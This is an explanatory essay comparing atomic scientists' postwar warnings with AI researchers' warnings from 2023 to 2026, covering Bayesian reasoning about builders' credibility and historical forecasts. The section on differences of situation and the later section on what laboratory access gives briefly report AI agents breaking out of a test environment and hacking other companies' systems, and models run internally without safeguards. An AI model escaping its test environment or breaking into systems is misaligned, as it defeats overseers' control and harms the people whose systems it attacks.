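# The credibility of builders who warn about their own technology

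## The atomic scientists and the AI researchers who gave warning

The people who build a dangerous technology are sometimes the ones who warn about it most loudly, and the public and governments must decide how far to believe them. In 1945 and 1946, scientists who had made the atomic bomb for the United States government campaigned to explain the weapon to the public and bring it under control. Since 2023, researchers and executives at the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models have warned that such systems could escape human control, or could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. Members of both groups knew things that few outsiders knew, and they had also helped to make the danger they described, which some listeners take as a reason to trust them and others as a reason not to.

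A "builder" here is anyone who worked on the technology they warn about, including people a company hired to study its dangers. The "atomic scientists" are veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to make the atomic bomb, who campaigned from 1945. The term also includes close allies such as Albert Einstein, who never worked on the project. "Frontier laboratories" are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A builder's warning can be sincere but wrong, and even a builder who is sincere and right may have no special claim to decide what should be done.

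### The bomb, 1942 to 1946

The scientists' movement grew out of the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where physicists produced the first engineered, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. John Mark Hansen, a political scientist at the same university, tells its story in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*. In 1943 the main work on the bomb moved to Oak Ridge, Tennessee; Hanford, Washington; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, and the scientists who stayed in Chicago had time to think about what governments would do with it. They included Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who in 1939 had helped to persuade Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that such a weapon was possible and that German scientists knew it. James Franck, a German physicist, had served in the First World War in the unit that introduced chlorine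 gas to the battlefield, and came to regret it deeply. The group also included Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist and fellow émigré, and John Simpson, one of the younger Americans. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb.

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, though the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message* also describes a more ordinary route, in which a graduate student's adviser was going to Los Alamos and encouraged the student to come. The work continued after Germany's defeat in May 1945 because the war with Japan went on, but the defeat led scientists in Chicago to ask again what the bomb was for. In June, a committee under Franck urged the government to demonstrate the weapon before using it on a city, and Szilard began collecting signatures.

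In the surviving version of his first text, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, written in early July, he asked the President to rule out atomic bombs altogether in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the laboratory signed it. He sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) reminded them that the world condemned Germans who had not protested against Nazi acts, and argued that scientists on the project would have far less excuse for silence.

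Szilard never submitted that version. He rewrote it to win broader support, and the final text of 17 July is milder. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare". He asked that the United States not use the bomb against Japan unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose after the war and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If those conditions were met, he asked that the President decide the question himself in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Looking beyond the war, the signers warned that if rival powers came to possess such weapons without any control, the cities of every nation would be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation.

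Seventy people signed the petition, including Szilard. Among them were an assistant director of the laboratory, the director of its biology division and Eugene Wigner, but eleven signers had "junior" in their job titles, and one was a "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*. Two later lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the signers' names and titles, infers from the lists themselves that officials probably drew them up to retaliate.

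The two bombs of August 1945 killed between 150,000 and 220,000 people, immediately or later, according to Hansen. With the secret out, the scientists could organise openly. Those at the Metallurgical Laboratory formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, one of the first of several such associations, and in December they launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which they edited and published on the university's campus. Veterans of the various sites had founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November. It was renamed the Federation of American Scientists early in 1946. The federation's *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945* attributes the change to a wish for a broader membership. By 1948 it had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*. From 1946 Einstein chaired another body, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money to educate the public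 about the bomb.

After the war, the movement wanted a civilian agency, answerable to the President and Congress, to take atomic energy out of military hands. It also wanted international control to head off an arms race, and an end to the secrecy under which its members had worked. Oppenheimer shared the aim of international control. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* credits him with seeing that the United States would have to work with even its deepest antagonists to contain the weapon.

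### AI, 2023 to 2026

Individual researchers had worried about advanced AI for years, and in March 2023 Elon Musk and many people in the field signed a letter seeking a pause in its development. The first collective warning from the builders themselves, including the heads of the laboratories, came two months later. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence whose signatories held that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists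 whose research on neural networks made the present systems possible. The organisers pointed out in *Statement on AI Extinction* that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta.

The sentence contains no request for a particular law or measure. Its stated purpose was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, and to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took them seriously. It therefore has much less content than Szilard's petition, and this probably helps explain how so many competitors could sign the statement.

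The next wave of warnings came from people leaving AI companies. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team responsible for controlling future AI systems more capable than humans. He complained publicly that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) opened with this remark. Daniel Kokotajlo and other safety researchers also left OpenAI that year, and in June a group of current and former employees published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked the laboratories to let staff raise concerns without punishment.

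In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left the company, warning that the world was in "peril". A researcher at OpenAI resigned the same week over ethical concerns, and Hieu Pham, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote that he could finally "feel the existential threat that AI is posing". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* noted, however, that most people at the companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without great damage.

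From July, the warnings were almost continuous. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter by the time it launched. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In the same month, Alex Turner, a safety researcher, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind because Google had signed an agreement with the Pentagon that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had first rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition against the agreement, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026).

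In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and made a public accusation against both it and OpenAI. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic endorsed the accusation. Days later Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which listed loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption among the risks, and concluded that "we must slow the pace" at which the industry improves its models. Altman publicly agreed. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned and called for a change of culture throughout the industry. The blogger Zvi remarks in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction and that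 his concerns are "mundane". Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost at least 14 senior figures during 2026, but that count does not measure protest because it includes people who ran operations and products.

In November a warning also came from Meta, whose leaders had been absent from the 2023 warnings. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* set his post beside Hinton's recent estimate that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reported that Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed within hours with one in which they argued for "limits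 on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

By then the requests had become far more specific than the sentence of 2023. In September Amodei had proposed that laboratories accept outside evaluators working inside them, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace of progress together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The November essay is a sketch of a statute for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five elements:

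- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally;
- mandatory testing and audits, with power for regulators to block a model;
- evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's;
- a waiting period, at first of 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, except in safety work;
- a bar on training or deploying models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

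Amodei calls stopping development neither feasible nor desirable. Turner goes further than Amodei in that he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for a law, although he too says that the United States and China will have to coordinate.

### Four kinds of AI speaker

These people have different ties to the laboratories, so they differ in what they currently know and in what they stand to gain or lose. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Wang are executives who warn about systems their own companies are training, and they have some power over that training. Current employees, such as Pham and most signatories of the July letter, have inside knowledge and a salary but usually no such power. Former employees, including Leike, Kokotajlo, Turner and Robinson, can speak more freely about what they saw, but their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Hinton, who left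 Google in the spring of 2023, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, are founders of the field who do not work at a laboratory. Their authority comes more from their expertise in the underlying science than from recent access to the systems.

The boundaries are loose. John Schulman signed the 2023 statement as a co-founder of OpenAI and the 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as chief scientist of another company, Thinking Machines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the 2026 letter, and it would be odd to put him in the same group as a junior engineer.

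In July 1945 Szilard and his co-signers were current employees. After the war, most of the campaigners came to resemble employees who left, though few had resigned in protest. They went back to universities because the job they had joined to do was finished. Einstein is closest to the founders of the field, since he contributed some of the physics and the famous letter but did not work on the weapon. The executives have no real counterpart among the atomic scientists. Oppenheimer ran a laboratory, but he owned no share of it and could not have decided to sell its product.

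### Three differences of situation

The Manhattan Project's scientists all worked for a wartime government that alone could decide whether to drop the bomb, and secrecy barred them from appealing to anyone else. AI researchers work for competing companies and publish their warnings on social media and personal websites. None of these companies can settle the matter alone. The employees who signed in July 2026 wrote that each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. When Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial", reasoning that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

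After August 1945, nobody had to take a physicist's word that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. The atomic scientists were forecasting the next stage, an arms race in which rival powers would hold ever larger weapons. The AI warnings depend much more on forecasts, because the outcomes that most alarm the speakers, loss of control and extinction, have not happened, though smaller incidents have. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Turner cites such episodes as evidence, telling interviewers that researchers are "saying there's smoke because there's smoke". People dispute how much these episodes reveal about a catastrophe, which was not true of the ruins of Hiroshima.

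The groups also differ in when they gave warning. The atomic scientists campaigned mostly after their work was done. Even Szilard's petition, the main exception, came when the bomb was almost ready and only its use was undecided. AI builders give their warnings while development continues, and many are still doing that work themselves. Robinson told the *New York Times* interviewer Ezra Klein that OpenAI had kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while training and deploying those same models. A company spokesman, replying to an earlier essay by Robinson, said that OpenAI pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down.

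## How to weigh a warning from someone who built the thing

Whether listeners trust builders more or less for having made the technology, they are guessing how much a warning reveals about its danger. Elementary probability can help them guess more carefully.

A listener starts with some estimate of how likely the danger is before anyone speaks. The arithmetic is easier with odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The warning multiplies these prior odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

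posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a speaker would have given the same warning whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener has no reason to change their belief. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a formal paper on how far to believe imperfect informants, calls such a source a "randomizer".

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), which introduces this kind of reasoning through an episode of the television detective series, uses a clue that multiplies the odds of guilt by 13. The detective already puts those odds between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, and the clue makes him practically sure. A jury that starts at about 1 to 100 ends up with little more than a suspicion. Two people can therefore give the same warning the same weight and still disagree about the danger.

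### From danger to belief to warning

A warning is evidence of danger at one remove, because what it reveals directly is something about the speaker. Let D mean that the danger is real, B that the speaker believes in it, and W that the speaker warns. Assume that the danger affects what speakers say only by affecting what they believe. Four probabilities then settle the matter:

- b₁ is the chance that the speaker believes in the danger if it is real;
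- b₀ is the chance that the speaker believes in it if it is not real;
- s is the chance that a speaker who believes in it gives a warning;
- f is the chance that a speaker who does not believe in it gives one anyway.

The likelihood ratio of the warning is

(s·b₁ + f·(1 − b₁)) / (s·b₀ + f·(1 − b₀))

The top line adds up the two ways a warning can arise when the danger is real: the speaker believes in the danger and warns, or doesn't believe in it and warns anyway. The bottom line does the same for when the danger is not real. Sincerity depends on s and f, since a warning is evidence of belief only if believers are more likely to give it. Accuracy depends on b₁ and b₀, which measure how closely the speaker's belief matches the facts.

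The ratio can't exceed b₁/b₀ as long as a speaker is more likely to warn when they believe in the danger, and more likely to believe in it when it is real. If nobody would warn without believing, f is zero, s cancels out, and the ratio is b₁/b₀. If f is above zero but below s, dividing both lines by (s − f) turns the ratio into (b₁ + c)/(b₀ + c), where c is f/(s − f). Adding the same positive amount to both lines pulls the ratio below b₁/b₀, towards 1.

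The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. The listener starts at 10% in every row.

| Speaker | s | f | b₁ | b₀ | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | about 14% |
| Pays to speak | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | about 28% |
| Perfectly sincere | any | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | about 31% |
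| Pays to speak, from a group picked for worry | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | about 13% |

In this example, the speaker who profits from alarm and the one who loses by speaking are equally good judges of the danger. The one who loses by speaking will often keep quiet even when worried, but a warning from that speaker moves the listener much further, because someone who was not worried would almost never have accepted the loss. Economists call this a costly signal. The strength of the warning as evidence depends on how many times more likely a speaker is to give it when worried than when not, which is 30 times for the speaker who loses by speaking and less than twice for the one who profits.

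The same figures can be used to interpret silence. If the speaker who stands to lose by warning says nothing, the listener's estimate should fall only from 10% to about 8%, because most worried people in that position would also have kept quiet. If the speaker who would have profited from alarm says nothing, the estimate should fall below 5%. Silence from junior employees is therefore weak evidence that there is no danger, at least where they could lose their jobs for speaking.

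In the last row the speaker is as sincere and gives up as much, but belongs to a group whose members would mostly believe in the danger whether or not it existed. Companies hire people to study the dangers of AI, and presumably those who already worry are more likely to apply. A graduate student who followed an adviser to Los Alamos had not been selected in this way, although the veterans who chose to campaign afterwards had selected themselves. With b₀ at 0.6, this warning is weaker evidence than the self-interested one at the top of the table. If worried people are also quicker to notice a real danger, the warning becomes only slightly stronger, and with b₁ raised to 0.95 the listener reaches about 15%. A resignation or a forfeited fortune is evidence that the speaker means the warning, but even a large sacrifice doesn't make the speaker a better judge of the danger.

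These calculations apply only when listeners have nothing but the speaker's word. If a builder also hands over test results or internal documents, listeners can examine that evidence directly, and the ceiling of b₁/b₀ no longer holds. Listeners also need to be clear about what the speaker believes. Someone could sign the 2023 statement while thinking extinction quite unlikely, so a signature is poor evidence that extinction is likely.

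A low probability of catastrophe can still justify action. *A defense of Columbo* separates what to believe from what to do, which also depends on the possible gains and losses. Its narrator, even when 99% sure of a suspect's guilt, would treat a serial killer differently from someone who committed a single crime of passion. A 14% chance of catastrophe may justify expensive precautions, but so may the 10% chance a listener assigned before hearing the warning.

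### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand witnesses

The more than 1,100 signatures on the open letter of July 2026 can't be treated as separate pieces of evidence, because multiplying their ratios would give an absurd result. Even at the low ratio for a speaker who profits from alarm, twenty signatures would raise a listener's estimate from 10% to more than 99%.

Multiplying the witnesses' ratios is legitimate only if the witnesses are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true or false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can judge specialists, works out what happens otherwise. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim. The ratio for the pair is X's ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which is the chance that Y agrees with X when the claim is true divided by the chance that Y agrees with X when it is false. For a disciple who accepts whatever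 a guru teaches, both chances are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and the disciple's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the figure is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and any number of them add no evidence beyond X's own belief.

Few AI researchers are disciples in this sense, but they read the same papers, discuss the same results and often move between the same few companies. Later signers of an open letter may also have seen who signed before them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the signers rely on the same evidence, so that either all of them believe in the danger or none does, and that each decides separately whether to sign. With the figures for the speaker who profits, one signature raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10% to about 14%,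 five raise it to about 27% and ten to about 31%. The next thousand add only a fraction of a percentage point, because by then the listener is almost sure the signers are sincere, and the main remaining doubt is whether the shared evidence misled them all.

More names do help when the signers reached their view by different routes. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the view without relying on the first, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or the second may have heard the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first had never considered, and found that they failed. Working for a different company is not enough. *A defense of Columbo* observes that when a medical test is repeated by other people in another laboratory, the second analysis is not independent if it relies on the same principle of measurement. By that standard,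 an engineer who has watched a model break out of a test environment and a biologist who has measured how much it helps with a pathogen corroborate each other better than two engineers who ran the same evaluation at rival firms. However, they corroborate only the general claim that such models are dangerous in some way.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman, for example, assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do, so he argues that creationists would gain no credibility from outnumbering the scientists. The point applies equally to the many employees of AI companies who remain confident that they can steer the technology, because they too share their evidence and surroundings.

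### How listeners respond to a speaker's reputation and motives

Psychologists began testing how audiences treat trusted and distrusted sources soon after the Second World War, and one of their trusted sources was Oppenheimer. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. Each article had two versions, which drew opposite conclusions from essentially the same facts, and the experimenters attributed each version to a trustworthy source for some students and an untrustworthy one for others. One article, on whether a practicable atomic submarine could be built at that time, was attributed to either Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a survey five days earlier, 93.7% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3%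 for *Pravda*.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions and read all four articles. The net share of readers who moved towards an article's conclusion, after subtracting those who moved away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap was wider on submarines, at 36.0% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The source made no significant difference to how many facts the students learned, so they understood the distrusted articles just as well but were less willing to accept their conclusions.

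Four weeks later, the advantage had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Oppenheimer's lead over *Pravda* had shrunk from 36 points to about 6. To explain this "sleeper effect", Hovland and Weiss suggest that readers forget the content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but stop connecting it with the writer before they forget it. If AI warnings work the same way, a listener who dismisses an executive's warning as self-serving may come to accept it once they no longer connect it with the executive. But Hovland and Weiss doubted that the effect would appear where people cannot think of an issue without recalling who took which side, and this may well be true of the best-known AI executives.

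The result is only indirect evidence about warnings, because Oppenheimer appeared as an authority on whether a machine was feasible. The experiment also had no neutral source for comparison, so it cannot show whether his name persuaded readers or *Pravda*'s put them off. Credibility does not always help, either. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reported two experiments on when a highly credible speaker persuades more than, less than, or as well as a less credible one, and concluded that the listener's initial opinion is important.

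A speaker with a poor reputation can still persuade by arguing against his own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested this in 1966 with a criminal as the speaker. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* reports that he was very persuasive when he called for stronger law enforcement, and explains that people trust those who seem to have nothing to gain. The effect depends on what the audience believes the speaker's interest is. A chief executive who asks for regulation gains credibility this way only with listeners who assume that regulation would hurt the company.

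The experiment closest to the builders' case separated two kinds of suspicion. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published it in 1978, and *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the design. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests, others that he had worked with industry. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

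Participants who knew of the speaker's environmental past expected it to have distorted his view of the issue, which the experimenters called a knowledge bias. When he spoke as they expected, they judged him sincere but discounted his position, and he persuaded them less than a speaker whose position went against his background. Participants who knew that he was addressing environmentalists expected him to adjust what he said to suit the audience, which the experimenters called a reporting bias. When he seemed to do so, they judged him insincere, and his speech was unpersuasive.

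These two suspicions correspond closely to the two halves of the likelihood ratio. Knowledge bias means that b₀ is close to b₁, since the speaker would hold the belief anyway. Reporting bias means that f is close to s, since the speaker would say the same thing without believing it. An employee who resigns from an AI company and gives up money to warn has largely answered the charge of reporting bias, but not the charge of knowledge bias. A listener who thinks that safety researchers arrive already convinced can accept that the resignation was entirely honest and still not be persuaded by the warning.

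In the studies that Wood reviews, speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and more expert, and they persuaded more people. But in a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said just what listeners expected lost a little credibility and was still as persuasive as someone about whom they had no expectations.

### Goldman's tests

Goldman asks how a layperson who cannot assess the technical question can still choose reasonably between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five kinds of evidence:

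- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' past record.

Laypeople have trouble judging the arguments directly because many of the premises are technical, but they can observe how experts respond to each other. If one expert regularly answers the other's points and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Fluency is a much poorer guide, since people can learn it through coaching. This test works only when experts exchange reasons. Critics can answer the arguments in Amodei's 2026 essays, but the one-sentence statement of 2023 contained none.

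Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that the candidate shares the field's methods and basic beliefs. Credentials therefore carry the same risk of shared error as a list of signatures. They are also limited to their subject. The physicists' credentials covered chain reactions and the effects of a bomb, but much less of the diplomacy they hoped would prevent an arms race.

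Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He stresses that interests can distort an opinion without making it dishonest. A bias that affects a whole field is harder for an outsider to see, and he mentions research communities that habitually overstate their findings to attract funding. Researchers whose budgets grow with public fear of AI can be suspected of bias, as can companies whose sales depend on public confidence. When both sides of a dispute have something to gain, comparing their interests may not show which is more credible.

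Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Laypeople can sometimes judge that record without being experts themselves, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right, especially when there were many possible answers and a lucky guess was unlikely, must have some special knowledge.

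By August 1945 the atomic scientists' predictions about physics had been confirmed, but their forecasts of what governments would do had not. AI builders have made many predictions about what the next models would be able to do, and outsiders can compare these with what happened. Predictions of human extinction can't be checked until it is too late to act on the result. A layperson has to judge them by the speaker's record on nearer and smaller questions, and a good record is weaker evidence the further the forecast goes beyond anything that has happened.

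## What builders know that outsiders do not

Insiders have the most authority when nobody else can give a warning. In June 1945 newspapers and universities could not debate the atomic bomb because the American government was keeping it secret. The scientists making the bomb asked what would follow its use, and very few other people could have done so.

### The Franck Report

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) came from a seven-member committee at the Metallurgical Laboratory that included Szilard and Rabinowitch. The members claimed no authority on national or international policy, but they spoke out because they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They also mentioned how long they had been thinking about the political consequences. Outsiders could not match their knowledge of the physics, but the scientists'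 lead in thinking about politics would last only until the secret came out.

Their argument starts from the technical judgement that scientists could promise no effective defence against the bomb. Protection would therefore have to come from politics, and the committee considered how the United States might stay safe alone. Secrecy would fail because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. Cornering the supply of uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, very probably had large deposits. Industrial superiority would bring more and better bombs, but an enemy who struck first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities beforehand, could still cripple the country. The only defence left was to scatter industry and city populations across the continent, and the committee admitted that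 the difficulties of doing so were "staggering".

The alternative was an international agreement. The committee believed that every great power would want one and that only mistrust could prevent it, so how the United States first revealed the weapon mattered a great deal. After a surprise attack on Japan, other countries would hardly trust an American proposal to abolish such bombs. The committee preferred a demonstration before representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

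The committee also argued that if agreement was hopeless, the arms race would begin as soon as the world learned of the bomb. The United States should therefore delay revealing it to lengthen its lead, provided the government kept funding the work in the meantime.

Physicists were the best available judges of whether other countries could build a bomb, but they had no similar advantage in judging whether demonstrating the bomb would win Soviet trust. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, also knew about the bomb, but Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that they found the report's recommendations unpersuasive.

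### What the Smyth Report gave away

Before Hiroshima, secrecy gave the atomic scientists a monopoly on knowledge of the bomb but prevented them from discussing it in public. The Franck Report was itself secret, produced in six copies with a printed warning about the Espionage Act.

The Army gave up part of the monopoly on knowledge of the atomic bomb when it published an official account on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, described the secret sites and the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. Smyth wrote for the country's scientists and engineers, who could explain the bomb to everyone else, because he did not expect the average citizen to follow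 the details. After that, people who had not worked on the bomb could check much of what the atomic scientists told the public about physics.

Outsiders could not check everything the builders of the atomic bomb said. Groves stated in his foreword to the *Smyth Report* (1945) that military security ruled out a full account, and project veterans who went beyond the published text risked prosecution. Officials could also edit a warning before the public read it. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, traces the changes the censors demanded. Some concerned thorium, a possible bomb material. Others had no technical justification. For example, the censors removed the argument that a surprise attack could destroy the chances of an agreement. They also made one sentence illegible. As far as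 Wellerstein can make out, it expressed the committee's fear that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany".

### The forecasts and the Soviet test

The committee estimated that, after the first demonstration of the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. The historian Michael Gordin collects many rival estimates in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, nearly all of them too long.

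| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949, counting from Hiroshima |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | about 1955 |
| Szilard, to Congress | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably the latter |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
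| Arthur Compton, wartime director of the Metallurgical Laboratory | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". He later called this a bad guess.

The committee's success needs some qualification because "overcoming a head start" could mean testing one bomb or building a stockpile. Elsewhere in the report, the committee wrote only that other countries might have bombs within ten years. Gordin finds the same vagueness in most of the estimates. People kept repeating "five years" as time passed, and they appeared to agree even though they had different ideas of what they were predicting.

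Groves knew more about the Manhattan Project than anyone else alive, but his estimates of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb were among the worst. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected the Soviet Union to take longer. Part of the reason is that Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. Franck's committee argued that a country as large as the Soviet Union must have some uranium of its own. This proved a better guide than Groves's secret knowledge, because uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful.

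The CIA's analysts, many of them veterans of the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, made a similar mistake. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, and that some of the calcium was going to a Soviet uranium works. The analysts discounted the reports because they trusted pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union did not have that much ore. Five days before the first Soviet test, they repeated their forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953.

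Knowing less does not necessarily make people better forecasters. In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed that the Soviet Union might need only two years to build an atomic bomb, while President Truman, according to War on the Rocks, thought it would never succeed. The physicists were also partly lucky. Many of them had known Soviet colleagues before the war and rightly respected them, but Gordin argues that Groves had named the obstacles that most slowed the Soviet project, including scarce uranium and ruined industry. Groves failed to foresee that Stalin would force an impoverished country to overcome them. He also seems not to have allowed for Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did.

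The clearest success of Franck's committee was the claim closest to physics, that a competent country could repeat the work. Even on technical matters, its members were experts only in their own part of the project. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but Los Alamos's first test, five weeks after their report, released about that much energy.

They were sometimes much too confident about politics. They were certain that once Americans understood the bomb, they would support every attempt to make its use impossible. Their main political warning is harder to judge. The United States bombed Japan without a demonstration, and there was no agreement on international control by the time of the Soviet test. But a demonstration in the desert might not have produced an agreement either.

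### What access to a laboratory gives

AI companies publish far more about their work than the Manhattan Project did, and outsiders can use many of the models. Employees still know things that outsiders do not.

Builders work with models before release, often in a more dangerous form than the public will see. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that companies often run their newest models internally with safeguards missing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that important safeguards were off during the tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. Chan inferred from those incidents that the safety tests published before a release may not reflect how the companies use the model.

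Employees also see unpublished results. In September 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build more capable ones. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports the claim, which readers cannot check.

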